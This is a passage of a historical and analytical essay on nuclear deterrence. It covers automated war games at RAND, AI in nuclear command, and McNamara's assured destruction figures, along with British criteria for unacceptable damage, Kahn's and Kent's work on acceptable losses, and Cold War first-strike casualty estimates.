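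Backward induction also creates a problem for deterrence. The tree begins after an attack, when retaliation can no longer prevent it. If the calculation favors not retaliating, and the enemy can work this out beforehand, the threat of retaliation becomes a weaker deterrent. A state therefore has a reason to appear more committed to retaliation than its own calculations support.

### Automating the players

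By the late 1970s the Defense Department had concluded that much of its nuclear analysis was shallow. *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) cites the analyst Fritz Ermarth, who complained of stereotyped missile duels and thought Soviet planners paid far more attention to surprise, deception and the survival of command systems. War games with human teams captured more of these factors, but they were slow, covered one scenario at a time and could not be repeated exactly.

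In 1980, RAND began building a system to automate the teams in war games. A program called Red Agent played the Soviet Union, Blue Agent played the United States, and Scenario Agent played all other countries. A fourth program, Force Agent, kept track of the forces and calculated the results of combat. The agents followed rules written by experts. Where the experts disagreed about Soviet behaviour, RAND wrote several sets of rules, called Ivan 1, Ivan 2 and so on. The American sets were called Sam 1 and Sam 2. An analyst could rerun a simulated war with a different Ivan and see what changed.

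Before choosing, an agent could look ahead by playing a game within the game against its own model of the opponent, which could be wrong. Red might escalate because it expected Blue to back down, even though the real Blue Agent had no rule for doing so in that situation. Davis and Winnefeld considered such mistakes essential to understanding escalation, and neither Code 50 nor Donelson's model could produce them.

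The agents chose among "analytic war plans", which are the closest documented match to a retaliation tree. *Improving the Military Content of Strategy Analysis Using Automated War Games* (Davis and Williams, 1982) describes these as rule-based versions of decision trees, covering objectives, escalation and how to end the war. Each plan had a more detailed "branched script", which divided wherever a leader had to make a decision or the outcome of a battle was uncertain. The plans were research tools, and Davis and Williams note that they differed markedly from the formal American war plans.

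An interim version simulated a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia that spread to Europe and ended in intercontinental nuclear war, although most of the early work went into the Southwest Asian stage. Bennett and Davis (1984), in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, reported that any or all of the players could be automated, but that using people and machines together effectively had proved very difficult. Davis remained enthusiastic, and in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* (1989) he argued that the rigour of writing an opponent's rules could change fundamental ideas about escalation. This benefit is more modest and more believable than predicting what Moscow would do.

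Rebuilding a strike plan during a war was a separate problem. *Dynamic Retargeting for U.S. Strategic Forces* (Jackson, 1982), written for the Defense Nuclear Agency, examined the steps involved. *Strategic target planning*, a study of targeting practice, raised the concern that targeting theory had outpaced what planners could do. It argued for better communications and more detailed intelligence to make rapid retargeting possible.

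DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took up this problem in the 1980s with the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment. The agency wanted to use artificial intelligence to turn reconnaissance into new targeting plans quickly enough to threaten mobile Soviet missiles, with people still carrying out the strikes. Plans finished months earlier would fail against mobile launchers because planners could not have known where the launchers would be. RAND had used its agents to explore which branch a leader might choose, while DARPA wanted to work out the targets within a branch after the war had begun.

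### Who generates the options now

Strategic Command's open interest in artificial intelligence is fairly new. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) contrasts the command's 2025 statement to Congress with the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review, which did not mention AI directly.

The uses Mishra and Reiner document are narrow. Some programs predict equipment failures. Another, called Pathfinder, combines data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD. Programs like these affect the first fork in the tree, where officers decide what sort of attack they are facing, but do not directly help choose the response. Mishra and Reiner write that within four or five years, military leaders can expect systems that generate and evaluate several courses of action in seconds.

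According to AFCEA, ISPAN already generates courses of action, but a program can do this with ordinary optimisation and no machine learning. The claim that modern AI now drafts American nuclear options is so far a weak inference. Researchers have put language models in charge of simulated nuclear crises, but those experiments do not show what software Strategic Command uses.

A faster option generator would help most with the slow part of planning, which is matching weapons, routes and timings to a new objective. It would not provide the probability that the enemy stops. It could also produce twenty options in the time a staff now needs for one, but all twenty could rest on the same mistaken assumption about the enemy.

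### Missing branches and wrong guesses

A computer can search a tree far more thoroughly than a person can, but only the branches that the tree contains. In RAND's system, the branched scripts determined which wars could occur. Davis and Williams knew this and wrote in unlikely events, such as a surprise Soviet breakthrough that "should not" happen, to see how the players coped. This was a sensible precaution, but it covered only surprises that someone had thought of.

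The people who devise the branches usually don't have to choose between them. Admiral James Ellis, a former head of Strategic Command, recalled that the president's guidance was less than two pages long and the Joint Staff's explanation of it was 26 pages. The Federation of American Scientists quotes him to show how officials can turn short guidance into many complex options that a president might not recognise.

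The enemy may not recognize a limited branch as limited, even if it is well designed. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the Soviets might not be able to distinguish an attack on military targets from an all-out attack, even if Washington announced the limit. About 800 of the plan's roughly 1,000 aim points were military, but many of them were near cities, and the fallout would have killed millions in any case. A modern option with two or three warheads would look very different, but the enemy would still have to see that the strike was small, believe that no more was coming, and decide to stop, perhaps with a damaged warning system and little time for its leaders to decide.

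Planners can reasonably reply to much of this that a president with minutes to decide cannot invent a careful strike. Former planners say that even a staff can assemble only a small one quickly. If nobody has prepared limited options, the president has to choose between doing nothing and doing something enormous. Reagan's officials argued similarly in the early 1980s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*. They rejected both surrender and suicidal all-out retaliation, and concluded that it was better to plan for something in between. In 1961, the Joint Chiefs feared that too many options would cause confusion under attack, but planners can address that concern by keeping the list short and clear rather than having only one plan.

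Critics can answer that a small, ready-made strike might tempt a president who would have refused to order a large one. This is plausible, though no evidence from a real nuclear crisis shows how often it would happen. On balance, the planners have the better argument about whether to include limited options, because a president can value having one without trusting any forecast of the enemy's response. Their argument gives much less support to software that ranks the options, because the ranking depends on that forecast. In the small tree above, a change of five percentage points was enough to reverse the ranking.

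## Unacceptable damage: how much destruction is meant to deter

Unacceptable damage is the level of destruction that a state believes its enemy's leaders would not risk. The state uses this forecast of their behaviour to decide how much retaliation should be enough to deter them. Unacceptable damage is easy to confuse with the damage that planners require at a single target. Planners can ask for a 90 per cent chance of severe damage to a steelworks and test parts of the calculation, but a damage expectancy, however high, does not show whether fear of losing the steelworks would have stopped the attack.

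The American war plan of 1964 set damage standards both for single targets and for the Soviet Union as a whole. According to a Joint Staff review obtained by the National Security Archive, planners aimed for a damage expectancy of 90 per cent at most targets and 95 per cent at the most urgent nuclear ones. The national standard came from the option to destroy the Soviet Union as a "viable" society. The Joint Staff thought the existing goals, including the destruction of 70 per cent of industrial floor space, would meet it. The standard for single targets rests at least partly on engineering, while the national one depends on a judgement about when a society stops being viable.

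### McNamara's number

Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, wanted enough deliverable weapons to destroy the Soviet Union as a viable society, which he defined as the loss of 30 per cent of its population and half its industry. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) traces this threshold to a conversation in September 1963, when McNamara asked General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, for a study of the forces the United States would need by 1969. The requirement became assured destruction, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage even after absorbing a first strike. McNamara put forces for damage limitation in a separate category.

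The figures soon changed. That December, the *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson* listed 150 cities and the Soviet government's controls. A year later, in a memo to the president, the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, McNamara asked for fewer deaths and more industrial damage. The State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises the best-known version, which comes from a 1971 book by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office.

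| Version | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| September 1963 | 30% | 50% |
| December 1963 | 30% (68 million people) | 50% |
| December 1964 | 25% (55 million people) | More than two-thirds |
| Enthoven and Smith's account | 20–25% | 50% |

McNamara conceded in 1964 that the question of how much destruction was needed to deter "cannot be answered precisely". He thought his figures reasonable because such losses would be "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation". This argument applied to industrialised nations in general and did not depend on who led the Soviet Union. Enthoven and Smith called the later figure a judgement by the secretary of defense, which the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted.

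The number was most useful in arguments about money. The Air Force wanted 250 or 750 Minuteman missiles beyond the thousand that McNamara recommended, and he replied that they would not significantly improve the outcome of a war. His 1964 memo made it a rule that, once the country could assure destruction, any further offensive weapons had to be justified by a reduction in American losses.

Assured destruction had much less effect on the war plan. In 1961, before McNamara had set any percentage, the Joint Chiefs estimated that the alert force alone would cause about 80 million Soviet casualties, or 37 per cent of the population. The 1964 plan still put Soviet nuclear forces first and treated cities and industry as a secondary concern. Assured destruction was a test of whether the United States had bought enough weapons, and a force could pass it even if planners aimed most of those weapons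 at other targets.

### Diminishing returns

McNamara's 1964 memo estimated the damage that different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do if they reached Soviet cities, assuming a population of 240 million with limited protection from fallout. The last column below, calculated from the memo's figures, gives the average number of deaths that each additional warhead would cause.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Industry destroyed | Deaths per additional warhead |
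|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 10% | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 million | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 million | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 million | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 45% | 79% | 38,000 |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 49% | 80% | 23,000 |

Each additional warhead destroys less because the first ones go to the biggest cities. In the memo's projections for 1970, the 50 largest Soviet cities held 18 per cent of the population and 52 per cent of the industry. The next 150 added only 12 per cent of the population and 21 per cent of the industry, and beyond those an attacker would be using large weapons on small towns.

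Meeting McNamara's 1964 standard of killing a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying two-thirds of Soviet industry would take between 200 and 400 warheads. Industrial damage levels off soon after that, and doubling the attack from 400 to 800 warheads would destroy only another 3 per cent of industry. The Systems Analysis Office's later estimates showed the same pattern at a higher level. An attack of 100 delivered megaton-equivalents would kill 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry, while 200 would kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry. Enthoven and Smith wrote that still larger attacks would bring sharply diminishing returns for their cost.

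The shape of the curve explains the number better than anything the Pentagon knew about Soviet leaders. The curve shows how many warheads each level of destruction would take, but not which level would deter an attack. About 50 warheads would have been enough if those leaders would have given up an attack for fear of losing 5 per cent of their people, but even 800 would have been too few if they had been willing to lose 40 per cent.

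The curve was uncertain. The later estimate of deaths from 100 warheads was about 50 per cent higher than the 1964 memo's. Soviet shelters could also have changed the curve. McNamara's staff calculated that a nationwide fallout shelter programme would reduce deaths from 400 warheads from 68 million to 51 million, which is below the 25 per cent standard. The Soviet Union could therefore have made the American force inadequate by this standard by building shelters, even if its leaders were no more willing to risk war.

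For China, the Joint Staff proposed a lower standard because the stricter one needed too many weapons. It considered a requirement to kill 30 per cent of all Chinese, or 212 million people, and found that this would take an "exorbitant weight of effort" because 84 per cent of the population was rural. It suggested killing 30 per cent of the urban population instead, about 34 million people by the same figures. It also proposed cutting the number of cities from 50 to 30 and the floor space to be destroyed from 70 to 50 per cent. The staff concluded that China would then no longer be a viable nation.

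### British cities and British submarines

British officials had the same problem with far fewer weapons. The most detailed open account is *Unacceptable Damage* (Ainslie, 2013), which draws on Ministry of Defence files in the National Archives. John Ainslie coordinated the Scottish Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, so he had a reason to make the planning look bad, but he quotes the files at length. For the 1959 city counts and the 1978 options, he also draws on the academic historians John Baylis, Kristan Stoddart and Peter Hennessy.

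In the 1950s a military research group called JIGSAW developed the idea of "breakdown", the point at which a country or a city stops functioning. The group studied places that had and had not collapsed in the Second World War, and estimated that a nation would break down if an attack affected half its total population or three-quarters of its urban population. Estimates of how many weapons this would take varied widely. One estimate for the Soviet Union was 300 to 500 one-megaton warheads, and another was 17,670.

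A committee on the future of the deterrent then picked 40 cities. JIGSAW calculated in 1959 that 44 one-megaton weapons, including four on Moscow and two on Leningrad, would kill 38 million people. The committee's chairman, Sir Robert Scott, thought 40 was excessive and arbitrary and proposed 10. The Royal Air Force thought 10 was too few, the Treasury wanted a low number to save money, and ministers settled on 15.

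In 1962 the Joint Intelligence Committee ranked Soviet cities by points for population, administration, economic importance, military command and telecommunications. It deliberately left out psychological and political factors, which is odd in an estimate of what another country would find unacceptable. The committee concluded that losing 20 major cities would be unacceptable, but that the certain loss of the five largest, including Moscow, might be enough because it would leave the Soviet Union at an unacceptable disadvantage against the United States. One Polaris submarine on patrol could meet the five-city standard, and two could meet the 20-city standard. The committee made its assessment before Britain acquired Polaris that December, so this criterion, at least, was not designed to fit the submarines.

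Later British damage thresholds are harder to justify. When the Soviet Union built missile defences around Moscow, a 1972 British study argued that the Russians must value most whatever they chose to defend, so a force able to penetrate those defences would necessarily be able to inflict unacceptable damage. This argument supported Chevaline, an expensive upgrade of Polaris. But by 1976 the Ministry of Defence could no longer guarantee a successful attack on Moscow with one submarine in the Atlantic. While it waited for Chevaline, it planned to attack 10 undefended cities instead, and then proposed that five would be enough.

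Planners also lowered the damage required within each city. In the early 1970s they assumed that a city would break down if half its buildings suffered severe damage and half its people died. By 1978 both figures were 40 per cent, and planners expected that a further 15 per cent of the people might need hospital treatment.

That year a group under Sir Antony Duff, a senior diplomat, proposed criteria for the force that would replace Polaris:

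- **Option 1:** destroy command bunkers inside and outside Moscow.
- **Option 2:** cause breakdown in Moscow, Leningrad and two other large cities.
- **Option 3a:** cause breakdown in 10 cities, leaving out Moscow.
- **Option 3b:** hit 30 targets with one warhead each, again leaving out Moscow.

Duff's group thought that any of these options would be adequate and that Option 1 was the most certain to deter. Option 1 would also need about twice as many warheads as any other option. Ainslie argues that it would have killed at least as many people immediately as a breakdown attack on Moscow, because warheads aimed at bunkers explode at ground level and spread more fallout.

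David Owen, the foreign secretary, thought this far too much. He doubted that Soviet leaders would risk even one major city for the limited gain from attacking Britain alone, and proposed a criterion of one million dead. Michael Quinlan, the ministry's leading official on nuclear policy, objected in a memo quoted by Defence IQ's *Trident Strike Needed 'To Kill 10M Russians'*. He argued that the Soviet Union's "threshold of horror" was different from Britain's because it had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War. He thought it "far from clear" that its leaders would find it unthinkable to lose less than half of one per cent of their population in exchange for western Europe. Quinlan wanted options about ten times as destructive, but admitted that "in this field nothing is provable".

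#### Choosing the weapon first

Ainslie's main charge is that the desire for particular weapons shaped the damage criteria. An internal Navy review had already chosen the American Trident C4 missile in 1977, before Duff's group began work. Officials then kept Duff's report from Owen and from Denis Healey, the chancellor, for six months. Its finding that Britain could deter without threatening Moscow would have weakened the case for Chevaline. Owen wanted cruise missiles, which could not readily meet Duff's harder options, so his number also suited the weapon he preferred.

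Ministers never really settled how much destruction was needed to deter. In December 1978 James Callaghan's small ministerial group called the options "unnecessarily exacting". A year later Margaret Thatcher's committee chose Trident C4, apparently without agreeing on a criterion. Officials had recommended C4 partly because it could attack bunkers. By July 1981 the ministry's chief scientist was arguing that C4 was too inaccurate for this and would need four warheads per bunker, while the newer D5 would need one. Britain bought the D5, but mainly to keep the same missile as the US Navy.

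The strongest support for Ainslie's charge comes from Quinlan, who helped to make the case for Trident. He later wrote that British planners had occasionally tried to start from the deterrent they needed, but that the "governing methodology" was to assess what an existing or intended force could do and then consider whether that was enough. Quinlan was describing the early years, but Ainslie thinks the description also fits the later ones, and the events of 1976 to 1981 support him. *Minimum Nuclear Deterrence Research* (Giles, Cleary and Ledgerwood, 2003), a study for the US Defense Department, found that the need to cut costs sometimes overrode strategy in deciding the size of the British force.

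### From the president's guidance to the target list

American guidance passes from the president through the secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs to Strategic Command. The events of 1974 show part of this process. In January, Richard Nixon asked for more limited options. In March, his defense secretary, James Schlesinger, reported to Congress that the Soviet missile build-up had fatally undercut assured destruction, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006). In April, Schlesinger issued the Department of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974).

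Schlesinger's guidance made recovery the main measure of damage in a general war. Planners were to reduce the enemy's economic power decisively and "prolong markedly" the time it needed to recover, so that it could not dominate the post-war world. The guidance turned this into instructions that a targeting staff could follow:

- Cause moderate damage to facilities that made up about 70 per cent of the economy supporting the enemy's war effort.
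- Aim at least one weapon at an industrial facility in each of the top 250 Soviet urban areas and the top 125 Chinese ones, ranked by economic worth.
- Aim at least one weapon at each major centre of government.
- Neutralise other targets critical to recovery, including military ones.

The guidance also capped the damage expectancy from American strategic weapons at each aim point, normally at 90 per cent. It ruled out homes as targets and stated that the intent was not to target civilians "per se", although heavy damage to homes and people might follow. With a weapon assigned to each of 250 urban areas, such damage would have been almost unavoidable, and the effect of recovery targeting on people in those cities would have been much the same as that of assured destruction.

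Officials had also used the figure of 70 per cent before, for different reasons. The older targeting policy, as quoted by the National Security Archive, required the destruction of 70 per cent of the "urban-industrial sector". Its purpose, according to the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, was to defeat the Soviet Union and end the war on favourable terms. In 1964 the Joint Staff defined the end of a viable society as the destruction of the same percentage of floor space.

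Planners also did not always follow the guidance. Burr writes that the targeting staff in Nebraska developed its plans without reference to Carter's and Reagan's instructions on limited options and sparing cities. Civilian officials gained some control in the mid-1980s but did not review the plans thoroughly until after the Cold War. The president formally decided how much destruction was enough, but for much of that period military planners had more practical influence over how much the plan would cause.

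The guidance is now being revised. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, previewed a review that will recommend more limited nuclear options, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). They said that declaratory policy, what the United States announces publicly about nuclear use, would not change. Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans* reported that on 24 November two senators asked for a classified briefing on the review.

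### What other states promise

No other nuclear state publishes anything like McNamara's percentages. Russia's deterrence policy of November 2024 calls for forces that can inflict guaranteed unacceptable damage on a potential enemy in any situation. India officially stated in January 2003 that its retaliation for a nuclear first strike would be "massive" and designed to inflict unacceptable damage. Emmanuel Macron said in a February 2020 speech that French forces could do unacceptable damage to an enemy's centres of power, meaning its political, economic and military nerve centres. In its 2019 defence white paper, China repeated its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first and described its arsenal as the minimum that national security requires, but did not specify how much damage that minimum should do.

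India's word "massive" leaves little room in its public policy for a small reply to a small attack. France names the kind of target but gives no quantity, while Russia's emphasis on "any situation" is mostly a requirement that its forces survive. An outsider cannot calculate from any of these statements how many warheads the state thinks it needs. This vagueness has an advantage, because an enemy could learn from a published threshold how much damage its defences had to prevent.

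Giles and colleagues compared how Britain, France and China had settled on arsenals of a few hundred weapons. Each country concluded that more weapons were superfluous beyond a certain level of destruction or, in the French view, destabilising. The calculations were "fuzzy", and none of the three could have afforded much more without harming its conventional forces or its economy. Giles and colleagues wrote that each country "made a virtue of its limitations". McNamara had more money, but he too stopped adding weapons when another no longer seemed worth its cost.

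### Can one number stand for a breaking point?

The percentage of people killed is a poor measure of unacceptable damage if the leaders mainly care about something else. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2024) judges in retrospect that the Kremlin valued the regime's survival above everything else, and notes that it spent 1 to 2 per cent of the country's economic output on underground command posts. Duff's group drew a similar conclusion from the bunkers and made targeting them its first option. General Curtis LeMay, who led the American bomber force in the 1950s, thought that professional soldiers feared losing their nuclear forces more than their cities. These theories lead to different target lists, so a plan that is adequate under one could be inadequate under another.

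The threshold also depends on what the attacker hopes to gain. Owen and Quinlan seemed to disagree about how many deaths the Soviet leaders would tolerate because they were considering different wars. Owen had in mind an attack on Britain alone, and Quinlan the conquest of western Europe. The prospect of a million deaths might deter the first but not the second.

Then there is the chance that the threat is empty. A leader who calculated coolly would hold back if

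chance of retaliation × damage from retaliation > gain from attacking

Suppose the gain from attacking is worth 10 and the damage from retaliation would cost 100, in invented units. A 20 per cent chance of retaliation gives an expected loss of 20, which is enough to deter, but a 5 per cent chance gives a loss of only 5, which is less than the gain. Raising the damage to 1,000 restores deterrence, because 5 per cent of 1,000 is 50. But if the larger threat is less believable and the chance drops to 0.5 per cent, the expected loss falls back to 5.

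Officials have used this relationship to argue against both small and very large threats. Quinlan thought a small threat would lack credibility because he doubted that an enemy would expect Britain to accept incineration in order to inflict a modest strike in return. Colby warned in 2026 that a president might refuse to order a strike whose consequences were out of all proportion to the dispute. In remarks quoted by Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), he called for a strategy tied to American interests that in some cases are "non-existential". The two were discussing different countries and crises and could both be right, so a single damage figure may not suit every case.

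History is a less useful guide than Quinlan suggested. The Soviet Union endured more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War, but its leaders did not choose that loss for the sake of some gain. Germany had invaded, and the alternative was conquest. A country fighting for survival may endure far more than its leaders would knowingly risk beforehand. The same distinction limits what can be inferred from the Harmon report, an early American study from 1949 that Burr reproduces. It concluded that 133 atomic bombs on Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent without bringing surrender. The prospect of such damage might still have been enough to prevent a war from starting.

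### How much is enough

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, thought the planners' numbers no longer reflected how political leaders think. In a 1969 *Foreign Affairs* essay, he argued that any real leader would see a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one of the country's own cities as a catastrophic blunder. Ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond anything in history. On this view, the differences between 200, 400 and 800 warheads matter to analysts but not to anyone with the power to start a war.

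Giles and colleagues reported a growing belief, for example among Chinese military planners, that the United States would not risk even one city. This is better evidence of what a rival believed about American leaders than of what those leaders would do.

In 1961 McNamara rejected "minimum deterrence," a small force based on submarines, because it could not threaten important military targets and, he thought, would not deter Soviet aggression against American allies. He also argued that the force had to allow for uncertainty. "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case," he said in *Mutual Deterrence*, so the United States had to be able to absorb the full weight of an attack and still destroy the attacker's society.

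Two different kinds of doubt are involved, and they multiply. Suppose a planner wants 200 warheads to reach their targets, and expects half the force to survive a surprise attack and 80 per cent of the survivors to arrive. The country then needs 500. If the planner fears that only a quarter will survive, it needs 1,000. If the planner also worries that the enemy is unusually tough, and doubles the number that must arrive, it needs 2,000. (All these figures are invented.)

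The margin for survival and delivery is sensible because weapons fail and enemies build defences, and test data and intelligence can at least narrow the range of likely losses. A margin for the enemy's toughness has no natural limit, because no evidence could show that it was large enough. It also adds little deterrence. In McNamara's own table, going from 400 delivered warheads to 800 raises Soviet deaths from 68 million to 94 million, and it is hard to imagine a leader who would accept the first figure but be deterred by the second.

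Bundy is therefore more convincing about a deliberate attack in ordinary times, while the planners' better argument is about a crisis. McNamara wrote in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that assured destruction had to work even when an enemy's alternatives might lead it to start a nuclear war. A leader who believes that an attack is coming anyway is no longer weighing the loss of a city against peace. But a larger threat may not do much to deter a leader who already expects terrible damage and may think that striking first would reduce it. McNamara had seen part of this difficulty in 1963, when he told Taylor that assured destruction should prevent a deliberate resort to general war and leave the country exposed "only to the danger of miscalculation".

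## Acceptable damage: how much loss a state would accept for itself

Acceptable damage is the level of loss a state would be prepared to suffer in pursuit of its aims. A leader considering a first strike to reduce the damage from an expected attack has to judge whether the country could bear the damage that remained. Phrases such as "acceptable devastation" imply a limit below which a war, or a particular way of fighting one, counts as tolerable.

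Acceptable damage is a value judgement about a state's own people, so no evidence could show that 10 million deaths is the right limit and 20 million the wrong one. It differs in this respect from unacceptable damage, which is a forecast of an enemy's behaviour and can turn out to be wrong. A limit on acceptable damage makes little sense unless the alternative is known, because "acceptable" nearly always means acceptable compared with something else, such as conquest or a worse war.

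### Kahn's argument

Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at RAND, made the best-known case for comparing such losses in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He rejected as false and dangerous the common belief that any nuclear war would end civilisation and that differences between nuclear wars therefore didn't matter. One of his tables listed "tragic but distinguishable postwar states", from 2 million American dead and a year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. Kahn argued that war might come by accident even if deterrence was strong, and that if shelters or defences could then reduce deaths from 80 million to 20 million, a government ought to know that and act on it.

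Kahn also thought that a country's promise to fight for an ally was believable only if the country could survive keeping it. He asked Americans how many American deaths they would accept to defend Europe, and reported that after some discussion most answers fell between 10 and 60 million. RAND's 1959 paper *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* argued more cautiously that the ability to fight a general war could make "a significant difference" to how the country fared, but would not keep it unscathed.

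The mathematician James Newman, reviewing Kahn's book in *Scientific American*, called it "a moral tract on mass murder". Disgust is a weak answer, since refusing to compare 20 million deaths with 80 million saves nobody. Other objections are stronger. The recovery times were guesses that looked like data when put in a table. Preparing to survive a war might make leaders more willing to risk one, and might convince the enemy that a first strike was coming. The enemy could also cancel the benefit of these preparations by building more missiles.

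Kahn was right that the outcomes of nuclear war differ. His argument is most persuasive for fallout shelters, which would save lives however the war began. It is much less persuasive for a first strike, because the leader ordering it has to predict which outcome will follow.

### What Kennedy's advisers calculated

A small, secret staff called the Net Evaluation Subcommittee estimated the results of a nuclear war for the president every year. Its 1958 report projected that 50 million of 179 million Americans would die but that the "balance of strength" would still favour the United States, according to the National Security Archive's *After Briefing on Likely Death Tolls, JFK Remarked* (2014). Official policy at the time defined "prevailing" as surviving "as a nation" while the enemy lost the will and ability to fight. That definition is close to an official standard for acceptable American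 losses, but it set no numerical limit.

During the Berlin crisis of 1961, officials considered whether striking first would limit losses. In September, the White House's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) proposed a small first strike on Soviet long-range forces. In October, an unsigned draft memo to the president, *Consequences of Thermonuclear War Under Various Conditions of Outbreak* (1961), estimated what might follow. Two years later, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963) gave much worse figures.

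| Estimate | How the war starts | American dead |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 memo | US strikes first, Soviet forces not on alert | Up to 9 million |
| 1961 memo | US strikes first, Soviet forces on alert | 47 million |
| 1961 memo | Soviet Union strikes first, then attacks cities | 90–115 million |
| 1963 report, for 1964 | US strikes first | 63 million |
| 1963 report, for 1964 | Soviet Union strikes first | 93 million |
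| 1963 report, for 1968 | Soviet Union strikes first | 134 million |

The 1961 memo called an American first strike "clearly preferred", but only in comparison with a Soviet one. It left out the case in which neither side attacked, which was the most likely alternative and is what happened. The result also depended heavily on whose deaths were counted. Soviet retaliation might kill another 35 million people in Western Europe if the surprise worked, and 64 million if it didn't, bringing the totals for a first strike to 44 million and 111 million. Soviet deaths appear in the memo only as a measure of what American forces could destroy.

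By 1963 a first strike offered much less protection. In the war games for 1964, it cut the number of Soviet weapons that reached the United States by 74 per cent, from 409 to 108, but cut American deaths by only 32 per cent. The Soviet planners in the game aimed their surviving weapons at cities, and, as in McNamara's table for Soviet cities, each additional weapon added fewer deaths.

The subcommittee also tested a hypothetical American force for 1968 that could destroy 98 or 99 per cent of known Soviet missiles. The force also had missile defences for 23 cities, blast shelters for 34 million people, and air defences that let through only 5 per cent of Soviet bombs. In this scenario, 51 million Americans died even though the United States struck first. RAND's *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970* similarly found that even a substantial increase in American missiles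 would leave many hardened Soviet ones intact.

In September 1963, General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, told Kennedy that if nuclear war broke out, "there is no way, no matter what we do, to avoid unacceptable damage", as quoted in the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018). Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a stalemate, but pre-emptive options stayed in the war plan. Johnson's staff had written that the planned weapons would not reduce the damage "to an acceptable level". They did not say what that level was, perhaps because every case they reported had at least 51 million dead.

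### Kent's study of damage limitation

In 1964 the Pentagon tried to work out what it would cost to reduce the damage from a Soviet attack. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, led the work for Harold Brown, the director of defence research, and described it in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent 2008). His team drew circles about five miles in radius, roughly the lethal range of a one-megaton bomb, over the most valuable parts of the country, starting with two in Manhattan. They assumed that the Soviet Union would see what defences the United States built and adjust its attack to do the most damage.

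The team looked for the cheapest mix of defences that would keep a given number of people alive. They moved money to whichever programme saved the most people per extra dollar, until an extra dollar saved the same number in every programme. Keeping 70 per cent of Americans alive would cost $28 billion: $12.8 billion for missile defence, $5.2 billion for fallout shelters, and about $10 billion for bomber defence, anti-submarine forces and missiles aimed at Soviet forces.

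The shelters would save by far the most lives per dollar. *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), by the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, estimated that they would save 40 to 60 million people in a wide range of attacks. That is about $90 to $130 per life saved if war came.

The Soviet Union could respond by building more missiles. Kent recalled telling McNamara that for every dollar the Soviets spent on them, the United States would have to spend about two to keep 70 per cent of its people alive, and probably six to keep 90 per cent alive. McNamara said this was a race the country probably wouldn't win, and that critics would point out that 70 per cent surviving meant "upwards of 60 million dead". He preferred to negotiate limits on defences with the Soviet Union.

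The study's published findings are more optimistic than this. Its summary states that the United States could keep "a significant potential to limit damage" at reasonable cost, and its cost ratios are only 0.8 to one at 70 per cent survival and 1.7 to one at 90 per cent. Kent said that the published figures relied on the official exchange rate for the rouble, and that the team corrected them before briefing McNamara. But the study states that its Soviet costs were already based on American manufacturers' prices, which doesn't fit his explanation. The policy conclusion is the same whichever version is right, because in both each further gain in survivors costs more than the last.

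Kent also wrote that damage limitation disappeared as a stated objective from McNamara's 1964 memo to the president. This is too strong. McNamara had given up on large programmes to limit damage, but in the memo he still judged whether to buy extra offensive weapons by whether they would reduce American losses.

The team never decided how many deaths were acceptable. The user entered the survival rate into the calculation, and the Pentagon's instructions left officials to judge afterwards how much to spend. The analysts did make one value judgement of their own when they dropped blast shelters for people in the largest cities, largely because shelters did nothing for factories. Shelters could compete with missile defence in saving lives, at least if nearly everyone reached them, so anyone who cared only about lives might have kept them in.

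### Has any government set a number?

No government is publicly known to have adopted a numerical limit for its own losses. McNamara was unwilling to defend 60 million deaths as a goal, but he did not choose another figure. Governments have reason not to write a limit down, because an enemy who learned it would know how much damage to threaten, and voters would learn how many of them their government was prepared to lose.

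There is less evidence about the Soviet Union. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) collected interviews with former Soviet officials for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. In one of the best-known stories from the project, Soviet leaders heard at a 1972 exercise that an American attack would kill 80 million of their people and destroy 85 per cent of industry. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, "trembled" when asked to press a button and wanted to know whether it was definitely an exercise, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). The story suggests that these losses were far more than Brezhnev would willingly have accepted, but it doesn't show what his limit was, or whether he had one.

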